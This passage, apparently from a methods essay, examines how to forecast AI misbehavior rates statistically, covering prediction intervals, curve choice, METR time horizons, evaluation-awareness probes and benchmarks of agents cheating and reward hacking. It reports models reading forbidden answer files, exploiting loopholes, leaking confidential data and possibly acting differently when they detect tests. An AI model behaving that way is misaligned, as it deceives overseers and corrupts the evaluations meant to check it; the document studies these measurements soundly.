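Two families got worse and two got better. The sample for judging whether newer models resist attacks better than older ones is therefore four changes, one per family. Their average is +1.5 points and their standard deviation is 8.7. With three degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about −12 to +15 points, if these families are typical of others. Even many more ratings of the same eight models would hardly narrow the interval. Because each family has only two generations,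 nobody can estimate how far a family's models scatter around their own trend.

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different rates for the older models. With those rates, Qwen barely changes, but the other three families still move in the same directions. Part of the rise for GPT and Claude may be due to refusals, because raters scored a flat refusal as harmless and the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often.

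Even the comparison of an old model with its successor rests on fewer independent observations than there are ratings. Ford and colleagues used 17 raters in the first round and 12 in the second. In their statistical model of harmfulness relative to GPT-4o, the standard errors are 0.06 or 0.07 for the other older models and 0.23 or 0.24 for the newer ones. This difference in standard errors is about what one would expect if separate panels of 17 and 12 people, some stricter than others, had judged the two generations. A shift in strictness between rounds can't explain the whole pattern, since it would have moved the ratings of all four families in the same direction.

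Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when someone counts repeated measurements of one thing as if they were measurements of many things. A formula quoted in *GYROval* (2026), a study of the cultural values that language models express, shows how much this can matter:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (measurements per group − 1)

ρ is the correlation between measurements in the same group, and dividing the total number of measurements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent measurements. Suppose ratings of the same model had a correlation of just 0.05. With about 10,280 ratings per model, the design effect would be about 515, so for conclusions about models in general, the 82,256 ratings would be equivalent to about 160 independent ones. Standard corrections for grouped data don't fully solve the problem when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives the usual minimum as about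 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. A single developer's series has far fewer models than that.

More test items help up to a point, but that point is easy to misjudge on a log scale. If the invented rates came from 200 runs per model, the 2% rate would represent four failures. The standard error of its logarithm would be about 0.5, nearly four times the scatter of 0.130 around the line. The close fit would then be partly luck, and an interval calculated from it would be too narrow. With 3,000 runs per model, the standard error would be about 0.04 for the 16% rate and 0.13 for the 2% rate. An analyst can therefore treat the sampling error as a minimum for s. The lowest rates are also the least certain on this scale, which violates the formula's assumption that every point has the same error variance.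 These are usually the latest rates, nearest the forecast.

### Scores of zero

The problem is especially serious when a model never misbehaves in a test, because its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

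| Runs without a failure | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% (the rule gives 15%) |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Opus 4.8, for example, never sent confidential information outside the company in 20 runs of one of the new misalignment scenarios, but its true rate could still be one in ten. A developer cannot get around the rule by running the same few scenarios thousands of times, because the runs have to be independent examples of the situations that matter.

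Zero also has no logarithm. As a rate approaches zero its logarithm falls without limit, so a model that scores 0% has no position on the chart and least squares can't use it. Analysts often substitute a small number, and that choice can determine the forecast. Suppose generation 5 of the invented series had no failures in 200 runs. Refitting the line to all five models gives:

| Rate substituted for 0 of 200 | Forecast for generation 8 |
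|---|---|
| 0.5%, as if one run had failed | 0.055% |
| 0.25%, as if half a run had failed | 0.024% |
| 0.01%, an arbitrary small constant | 0.0005% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of about 100, and none of that difference comes from data. Dropping the model removes the best score from the series and makes the decline look slower, so that isn't a solution either.

A better method is to model the number of failures instead of the logarithm of the rate. Logistic and Poisson regression can handle a zero like any other count, and the analyst can calculate its probability. The original line predicted a failure rate of 1.1% for generation 5. At that rate, 200 runs would produce no failures about 11% of the time, so the zero is compatible with the old trend and gives little reason to make the line steeper. Zero failures in 3,000 runs would give good reason to, since the old trend predicted about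 34. The simplest versions of these regressions assume that only sampling error separates a model from the curve, which again treats many items as if they were many models. The analyst needs to add a term for scatter between generations, but four models give a very poor estimate of it.

When several models in a row score zero, as the Claude models did on the blackmail test, an analyst can state an upper limit on each model's rate but can't tell whether the underlying rate is falling, flat or rising below those limits.

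### What the interval leaves out

All the intervals above are probably too narrow. Chatfield reports that in practice more than 5% of new observations fall outside 95% intervals, and lists several causes. The errors may not follow a normal distribution, or the data may contain outliers. The forecast may depend on another quantity that also needs forecasting, as it does when capability is on the horizontal axis. The analyst may have chosen the wrong curve, or the process may change. Chatfield also lists error in the estimated slope and intercept, which is the only one of these causes the formula accounts for. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* adds that for most time-series models, forecasters leave out even this error and count only the random error.

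One of Penn State's conditions for using the formula is that the new point should lie within the range of the data, and every forecast of a future generation violates it. Within that range, the neighboring points would show some sign of a bend in the line. At generation 8, no data would show a bend, and the interval widens only to allow for error in the slope, because the formula assumes the line is straight.

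Choosing a lower probability makes the interval narrower, so it looks more useful, but doesn't improve the forecast. With a 90% multiplier of 2.92, the interval for generation 8 would run from 0.05% to 0.40%. Chatfield prefers 90% or even 80% intervals because the extreme tails depend so heavily on the assumed shape of the errors. He also recommends stating that the calculation assumes "the future is like the past with all the dangers this entails." Using lower probabilities is sensible for sales or inventory, but in alignment people usually worry about the outcomes in the upper tail, so a 95% interval with its assumptions written beside it seems better.

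That assumption matters more than anything in the formula. For generation 7, the regression line gives a 95% interval from 0.08% to 1.0%. But if the developer stops improving its recipe, the same four scores are also consistent with rates of 2.2% and 7.5%, both above that interval.

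## Trying other curves on the same points

All the intervals for generation 8 assume that the logarithm of the misbehavior rate falls by the same average amount with each generation. An analyst can find out how much a forecast depends on this functional form (the type of curve behind the data) by fitting other curves to the same scores.

### Four refits

Two simple choices are a straight line and a quadratic, which adds a squared term so the curve can bend. An analyst can fit either to the invented rates of 16%, 9%, 5% and 2% or to their natural logarithms, which makes four fits.

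| Curve | R-squared for the rates | R-squared for their logarithms | Generation 5 | Generation 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line on raw rates | 0.962 | 0.83 | −3.5% | −17.3% |
| Line on log rates | 0.983 | 0.986 | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| Quadratic on raw rates | 0.998 | 0.997 | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| Quadratic on log rates | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.73% | 0.012% |

The line fitted to the raw rates goes below zero at generation 5, so we can discard it. The other three curves give possible rates, but their forecasts for generation 8 differ by a factor of nearly 1,000.

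R-squared values from different scales aren't directly comparable, because variation in the rates is a different quantity from variation in their logarithms. The line fitted to raw rates misses generation 4 by 0.9 percentage points, which is small compared with the fall from 16% to 2%. On the log scale the same miss is large, because the line predicts 1.1% and the model scored 2%. To compare curves, an analyst first has to convert the predictions to one scale, as the table does.

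Here the conversion doesn't help much. The two quadratics fit almost equally well on both scales, and their values differ by less than 0.2 points at every generation from 1 to 4. Their equations are:

rate in percent = 24.5 − 9.6 × generation + generation²

log rate = −1.507 − 0.256 × generation − 0.0852 × generation²

The two quadratics bend in opposite directions because the decline across the four rates is slowing in percentage points (drops of 7, 4 and 3) but speeding up in proportional terms (drops of 44%, 44% and 60%). The quadratic on raw rates extends the slowdown until the curve bottoms out just before generation 5 and turns upward. The quadratic on log rates extends the acceleration.

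These bends hardly matter within the data. Compared with the straight line, the bend in the raw quadratic moves the predicted rate by 1 point at each of the four observed generations, but by 29 points at generation 8. The bend in the log quadratic changes the predicted rate by about 9% at each observed generation, but reduces it by a factor of 12 at generation 8. We can therefore learn very little from a good fit to generations 1 to 4 about which bend to trust later.

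The bends also depend on the outcomes of very few test runs. Suppose each rate came from 200 runs, so that generation 4 misbehaved in four. If it had misbehaved in six (3%), the log quadratic would forecast 0.50% for generation 8 instead of 0.012%.

A prediction interval gives some warning of this. A quadratic has three parameters, so fitting it to four points leaves one degree of freedom and a t multiplier of 12.7. The interval for the raw quadratic at generation 8 is therefore 11.7% plus or minus 84 percentage points. The interval for the log-linear curve, 0.03% to 0.66%, looks far more informative only because the analyst has ruled out a bend in advance. A cubic leaves no degrees of freedom. It passes exactly through all four raw rates, giving an R-squared of 1, and forecasts −40%.

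### Floors, thresholds and reversals

Polynomials are convenient, but there is no reason to think misbehavior follows one. It is more useful to start with how behavior might change and write down the curve that would produce. In the equations below, g is the generation number and the results are in percent.

| Curve | Equation | R-squared for the rates | Generation 5 | Generation 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
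| Floor | 1 + 15.2 × 0.5^(g − 1) | 0.990 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Threshold | The log-linear curve, plus 20 from generation 7 onward | 0.983 | 1.1% | 20% |
| Reversal | 16.4 × 0.5^(g − 1) + 0.05 × 2^(g − 1) | 0.987 | 1.8% | 6.5% |

A floor could come from the test or from the model. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, the measured rate will level off near 1% however well the model behaves. The model may also have a small rate of lapses that training never removes. When modeling AI agents' success on tasks, METR tried capping the success rate at 99.5% even for very easy tasks, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

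The floor curve predicts 2.9% for generation 4, above the observed 2%. But at a true rate of 2.9%, 200 runs would produce four failures or fewer about three times in ten, so the data don't rule out the curve.

A threshold is plausible where misbehavior requires a skill. A model that can't find a way out of its sandbox will never escape, whatever its inclinations, so scores on that behavior will be excellent until a later generation acquires the skill. Similarly, a model might behave differently once it can reliably tell tests from real use. The jump in the table is 20 points and comes at generation 7, but both numbers are arbitrary. The first four scores don't depend on either number, so no fitting method could estimate them from those scores.

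A reversal requires two kinds of misbehavior in the same score. In the table, crude faults start at 16.4% and halve with each generation because the developer finds and fixes them. Subtler faults start at 0.05% and double as models become more capable. At generation 4, the subtle faults account for 0.4 points of a total of about 2.5%, and the overall rate is still falling. By generation 8, they account for 6.4 points out of 6.5. An analyst with separate scores for the two kinds of fault would detect the rise several generations earlier, which is another reason to be careful with composite scores.

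Except for the line on raw rates, the curves nearly agree about generation 5. Their forecasts run from 0.7% to 1.9%, all inside the interval of 0.46% to 2.7% calculated from the log-linear curve, so generation 5's score probably won't show which curve is right. By generation 6, the forecasts run from 0.2% to 2.9%. A test with several thousand runs could tell these apart if individual models don't scatter too widely, although the threshold curve would still look exactly like the log-linear one.

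### Why statistical selection fails

Statisticians have formal methods for choosing between curves. A common one is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalizes every quantity the analyst had to estimate. For least-squares fits it is, apart from a constant,

AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of the squared residuals, and k is the number of estimated quantities. Lower is better. A line has k = 3, for its intercept, its slope and the variance of the errors. A quadratic has k = 4.

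In small samples AIC favors complicated curves too strongly, so statisticians add a correction:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

For a line fitted to four models, n − k − 1 is zero, so the corrected criterion is undefined. For a quadratic, the denominator is −1 and the correction becomes a meaningless bonus of 40 for having more terms. Among simple curves, only a flat line can be scored with four points.

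| Models | Correction for a line | Correction for a quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Undefined | −40 (meaningless) |
| 5 | 24 | Undefined |
| 6 | 12 | 40 |
| 8 | 6 | 13.3 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 4 |

Even with six models, a quadratic would need to cut the sum of squared residuals by a factor of about 150 to beat a line. In the invented series, the quadratic on raw rates cuts it by a factor of only 21, from 4.2 to 0.2. With so few points, an extra term often produces a large improvement by chance.

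The uncorrected AIC at least gives an answer, and it ranks both quadratics above the corresponding lines. After adjusting for the difference in scale, however, the AICs of the two quadratics differ by only 0.2. That is practically a tie, even though one quadratic forecasts 11.7% and the other 0.012%.

Cross-validation is a more direct method. The analyst hides part of the data, fits each curve to the rest, and checks the predictions. When generation 4 is hidden, the line on log rates predicts a score of 2.8%, the quadratic on log rates 2.7%, and the quadratic on raw rates 4%. The true score was 2%, which is mild evidence against the quadratic on raw rates. But this is a single trial, and it tests a forecast one generation ahead, while the question is about four generations ahead.

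### Averaging the curves

If the data can't pick a curve, a forecaster can keep several and weight them. This is model averaging. In its Bayesian form, each curve starts with a prior weight, the probability the analyst gave it before seeing the scores, and the data then update it:

new weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the observed scores under that curve

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to," and the analyst rescales the new weights to add up to 100%. With plenty of data, the second factor dominates, and people who began with different priors end up with similar weights.

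If each invented rate came from 200 runs, the four observed counts would be 32, 18, 10 and 4 failures. The second factor, the chance of getting exactly these counts, differs by less than a fifth among the log-linear, floor, threshold and reversal curves specified above. With four models, the new weights are therefore practically the same as the prior ones.

The table shows the results when two invented analysts average the same four curves. The first believes developers will keep fixing faults at a steady pace, while the second takes new kinds of misbehavior more seriously.

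| Curve | Forecast for generation 8 | First analyst's weight | Second analyst's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 0.14% | 90% | 50% |
| Floor | 1.1% | 9% | 20% |
| Reversal | 6.5% | 1% | 20% |
| Threshold | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 0.3% | 3.6% |

The averages differ by a factor of 12 because the analysts' opinions differ. More than half of the second analyst's 3.6% comes from the threshold curve, which has a weight of only 10% and whose jump is made up. The average is also a rate that no curve predicts. I think showing the separate forecasts with their weights is more honest, because readers can then substitute other weights.

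Averaging still has an advantage over picking one curve, because it stops the analyst from treating an unlikely but serious outcome as impossible. The analyst can also base priors on knowledge instead of guesses. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends understanding the process that generates a trend, the way an epidemiologist knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it.

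When nobody understands a process, the essay defaults to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. In its version, a trend that has lasted a time t has a probability of t/(t + s) of lasting a further time s. The essay dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, seven years ago, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

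The trend in the invented series has held for three steps, so the same formula gives it a 3/7 chance, or 43%, of holding for the four more steps to generation 8. This is a useful check on a 90% estimate for the log-linear curve. But the formula doesn't predict whether the rate would level off or rise after the trend ends. It also assumes that the analyst found the trend at a random moment, while people tend to start charting a behavior just when it has begun to change noticeably.

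### Four shapes for METR's time horizons

METR's data on time horizons are much better suited to curve fitting. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had horizons for 33 models on the old set and had re-estimated 14 of them on the new one. METR made all the measurements with one method, and the old series goes back to 2019. A time horizon also has no upper limit, so it could grow exponentially, whereas a misbehavior rate must stay between 0% and 100%.

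METR fits an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that this curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR considers a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, a poor fit because it sees no sign of growth slowing. It adds that the early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can "yield wildly different asymptotes," or ceilings.

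*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, fits four curves to how model ability changes with release date. Like the ECI, it places models and tests on one scale of ability and difficulty, but its tests are METR's individual tasks, which tend to be harder the longer people need to complete them. A linear rise in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic makes growth faster than exponential, a power law can make it faster or slower, and a saturating curve levels off.

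All four curves predicted left-out observations about equally well. The table gives the average predicted date for two horizons, with 95% intervals. Some forecasters associate the longer horizon, 125 years of human work, with fully automated programming.

| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
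| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves give average dates that are 10 months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. Each curve's interval for the 125-year horizon is correct for that curve but excludes the other curve's average date. The reanalysis concludes that priors dominate here.

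An analyst who weights the quadratic and the power law equally gets an average date of about March 2030 for the 125-year horizon. Adding the linear curve and weighting all three equally moves the average to about the end of 2030. If the saturating curve gets any weight, an average date no longer makes sense, because that curve almost never reaches the threshold. The analyst then has to report the probability of reaching the threshold by a given year.

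The reanalysis also fitted a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some finite date. The estimated date barely differed from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that some of the shapes would be a poor fit for METR's older measurements, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. With all the data included, the four shapes still scored about the same, even though a longer series should help tell them apart. The earlier models also introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. According to the reanalysis, all its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human completion times as exact.

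### The curve behind each data point

METR also has to choose a type of curve to estimate the time horizons themselves. For each model, it fits a logistic curve to the success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR tried about a dozen alternatives to the logistic curve.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model then measured, reasonable alternative curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%. Models further from the limit of the task set were less affected, so the choice of curve matters most for the latest point, which also strongly influences any forecast.

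In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. Removing them made the curve steeper, which moved the crossing to a shorter length.

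METR could compare these curves by cross-validation because it has over 200 tasks. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, though several other curves did nearly as well. Cross-validation can pick a good curve for the task lengths covered, but not for longer tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

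A misbehavior score can have the same problem if an analyst derives it from a fitted curve, for example by estimating how many attempts an attacker needs for a 50% chance of success.

### A sigmoid from early 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to METR's horizons for the 15 models that METR had labeled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before the preprint's date.

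A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve was therefore at a little over 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 3.4 hours.

The fit depended heavily on the vertical scale. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself. Under Ge and colleagues' method, missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) by a factor of two counts about 1,000 times as much as missing the first GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) by the same factor. The curve was therefore largely determined by the last few models, whose horizons had risen in a nearly straight line.

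The average squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, since the two curves were fitted by minimizing different errors and both were tested on the data used to fit them.

Newer measurements soon passed the ceiling.

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (old tasks) | 1.4 |
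| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 4.7 or more |

METR posted the Opus 4.5 result in December 2025, before the date on the preprint, but its interval of 1.8 to 21 hours included the ceiling. Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. Even without the public tasks, its horizon is just over 7 hours, twice the ceiling. METR's switch to new tasks explains part of the gap, but the largest increase it caused for a recent model was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by that much would bring it only to 5.3 hours.

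*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* treats this as the leading example of forecasters assuming that a trend will bend just as they study it. That is a bit harsh, because Ge and colleagues wrote that they were trying to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts," not establish a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. A later conference version, *Position*, repeats the caveat but has a firmer title, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially."

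They also made a better argument than the single sigmoid. Their main model treats a horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. When several technologies multiply one another's effects and mature at different times, their product can look exponential until the last one levels off. After that, growth continues only if a new technology arrives. The fitted model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened afterward, so the results for Opus 4.6 couldn't be used to test it.

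Later evidence also counts against that version. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports on METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). He says recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The exponential curve did better than the sigmoid, but it also had to be refitted. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the new tasks. Over that period, doubling every seven months, as in METR's original trend, would have raised the horizon to 6.9 hours, and doubling every 89 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024, would have raised it to 9.4. Both are below Opus 4.6's 12 hours, but the gaps are well within the measurement error. *I underestimated AI capabilities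 again* describes a METR researcher's software forecasts from January 14, 2026, which also seemed much too conservative within about a month.

Still, the steepest curve is not always the safest choice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks with checkable answers. It reports that on OpenAI's own internal work, the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A curve that forecasts later test scores well can therefore mislead about performance outside the test, and the same could happen with an audit of misbehavior.

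Additional data sometimes do favor one shape over another. On Anthropic's capability index, they favored a lasting change of slope over a jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* considers a jump at Mythos defensible based on the public models alone, but not once the internal models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that progress on the index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't check the estimate well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

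## Getting more data points: size suites, other developers and hierarchical models

A fifth and sixth generation would narrow the prediction interval and help an analyst choose between curves, but a developer may need a year to release them. In the meantime, the analyst can add the smaller versions that developers often release, or models from competitors. Adding smaller versions requires the assumption that size has the same effect under the next training recipe, and adding competitors' models requires the assumption that developers resemble one another.

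### Models of several sizes

A size suite, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same recipe, lets an analyst estimate the effect of size alone. For the invented series, that estimate would help the analyst choose between the earlier forecasts of 0.29% and 7.5% for a developer that stops improving its recipe.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is one behavior researchers have measured this way. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 15 open models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they averaged a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, separately for prompts about being tested and prompts about ordinary use. They used the difference between the two averages as a probe to score 400 other prompts.

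Their measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They took each model's best layer and reported that its distance from 0.5 follows a power law:

distance = a × size^k

This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Chaudhary and colleagues say it can be used to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models.

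That claim goes well beyond the evidence. Recognizing a test isn't the same as deceiving the testers, and the paper gives no exponent, R-squared or interval for the fit. A power law rises without limit while the distance can't exceed 0.5, so the law has to fail at some size. The smallest model is a Gemma and the largest is a Llama, so a rise over the full range is partly a comparison of families. The paper also leaves out the Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, because earlier research had suggested that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

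Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen. The last column below gives the slope of a least-squares line through his scores.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | AUROC, smallest to largest | Change per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
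| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | −0.002 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | −0.113 |

No family's scores rise steadily. The 95% interval for Qwen's slope runs from −0.029 to +0.024, so six sizes are too few to show whether the slope is positive or negative. The three Gemma scores fall almost exactly on a line, with an R-squared above 0.999, but with 400 prompts each score has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so the close fit must be partly luck.

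The two studies disagree less than they first seem to, because both found that scores don't increase with size in Qwen 2.5, the only family they share. Manek also ran two checks for memorized test questions and found no sign of them in Qwen, which weakens the case for leaving it out. The power law might still describe Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, but it doesn't hold for Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2, so it is a poor basis for forecasting an untested family.

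Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. Gemma's accuracy fell from 77% for the smallest model to 51% for the largest, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen's accuracy rose slightly with size, with the three largest models doing better than the three smallest, though the probe showed no trend for Qwen. The layer where the probe worked best also changed, from one of the last few in Qwen's 1.5 and 3 billion parameter models to one of the first few in its two largest. A researcher who probed only late layers might have mistaken this change for a loss of awareness.

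The assumption that models in a size suite share nearly the same recipe also needs checking. According to its 2024 technical report on Gemma 2, Google trained the 2 and 9 billion parameter models to imitate a larger model, but trained the 27 billion parameter model from scratch. That difference could explain some of Gemma's decline with size.

Even a clean size suite shows the effect of size under only one recipe, and the effect may differ under the next. Its largest model is also usually well below the frontier. Probes need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can use them only on open models, and the largest in these two studies has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Forecasting for a frontier model would require both extrapolating in size and assuming that the recipe stays the same.

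### Models from other developers

Pooling several developers' models into one analysis adds frontier models, which size suites rarely include, but it also introduces every difference between the companies. Two independent tests of cheating show how large those differences can be.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to the news site Fakti.bg, the rates over 25 scenarios were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One run of each scenario can't produce a rate of 0.8%, so Gray Swan must have used repeated runs or partial scores. A single scenario could account for the difference between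 0.8% and 4.1%, but not for the difference between 4% and 50%.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, give agents difficult work along with a chance to cheat. In one environment, an agent in a geography tournament has to work out where someone took a photograph. The image's metadata mentions a file that contains the coordinates. Noticing the mention is fine, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tested nine agents in ten categories and averaged the categories equally. (One category, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its estimates toward the user's views.)

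| Agent | Developer | CheatBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 78% |

Three of these models also have published Gray Swan rates. Opus 5.5 has a far lower rate than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on both tests, but which of those two does worse depends on the test. Between the two tests, the rates differ by 7 points for Opus 5.5, 12 for Gemini and 27 for Grok. Three models can't establish much more than the very large difference that appears on both tests.

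The uneven gaps also mean that no fixed correction would convert one test's scores into the other's. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% on CheatBench, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% on Gray Swan's test. Joining these scores into one trend would suggest that OpenAI had almost eliminated cheating. Doing the same for Fable would suggest nearly as large an improvement, from 46% for version 5.1 on CheatBench to 4.1% for version 5.2 on Gray Swan's test. Both models may have improved, but neither pair of scores can show by how much.

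CheatBench also has some results for earlier models, which let us compare developers and generations on one test. The Google and OpenAI rows average the six tasks for which Phan and colleagues report separate rates for both models. The other two rows average nine categories, excluding sycophancy. The last column uses unrounded averages.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Change, in points |
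|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74% | +65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 38% | GPT-6 Astra, 43% | +5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, 86% | Grok 4.7, 85% | −1 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5, 49% | Opus 5.5, 11% | −37 |

The average change is about +8 points, but Google's and Anthropic's changes are far from that. The rows also cover different lengths of time, and Google's row compares a Pro model with a smaller Flash model. OpenAI's small overall change includes large changes in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, cheating fell from 95% to 35% in creative writing and rose from 5% to 70% in protein design.

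The gap between xAI and Anthropic was about 38 points with Grok 4.6 and Opus 5, and 74 points with their successors. Differences between developers are large, but they can change from one generation to the next, so an analyst can't measure them once and subtract them.

Some of the differences arise because the researchers ran each agent in its own developer's harness. When Phan and colleagues ran six models in one common harness, the average for Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 42% to 97%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell slightly. Wording matters as much. Adding the sentence "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 47% to 4% and Fable 5.1's from 46% to 16%, but raised Gemini's from 75% to 80%. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, one of the CheatBench researchers, describes current models as "extremely rabid instruction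 followers." A test with explicit rules can therefore rank developers differently from one with implicit rules. If the rules in Gray Swan's scenarios are explicit, that might explain part of GPT-6.2 Astra's very low rate.

### How many independent models there are

Models from one developer share data, methods and staff, so they aren't independent evidence about AI models in general. The design effect, introduced above for repeated ratings of one model, also measures the loss from repeated models by one developer. Suppose an analyst averages the misbehavior rates of 30 models, six from each of five developers, and rates within a developer have a correlation of 0.7:

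design effect = 1 + 0.7 × (6 − 1) = 4.5

30 / 4.5 = 6.7

For estimating the average, the 30 models carry about as much information as seven independent ones. More models from the same developers would hardly help. Even 600 from each, or 3,000 in total, would be equivalent to only 7.1 independent models, because the equivalent number can never exceed the number of developers divided by the correlation.

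Real collections often have this structure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for reward hacking on Gray Swan's tracker. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a test in which all five models, also from OpenAI and Anthropic, took shortcuts or prohibited actions on cybersecurity tasks. The test therefore provides little evidence about other developers.

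The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, and the actual value depends on the test. In the CheatBench results, the two Claude models differ by 35 points and the two GPT models by 25, while models from different developers differ by 25 on average. That suggests a correlation near zero, although two pairs are too few for a reliable estimate. Gray Swan's results look much more clustered by developer.

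A design effect calculated for an average also doesn't apply to a trend. If one developer's models all score 20 points higher than another's, that difference cancels when an analyst compares each model with its own predecessor. The design effect for a trend depends instead on how much the developers' slopes differ.

### A slope for each developer

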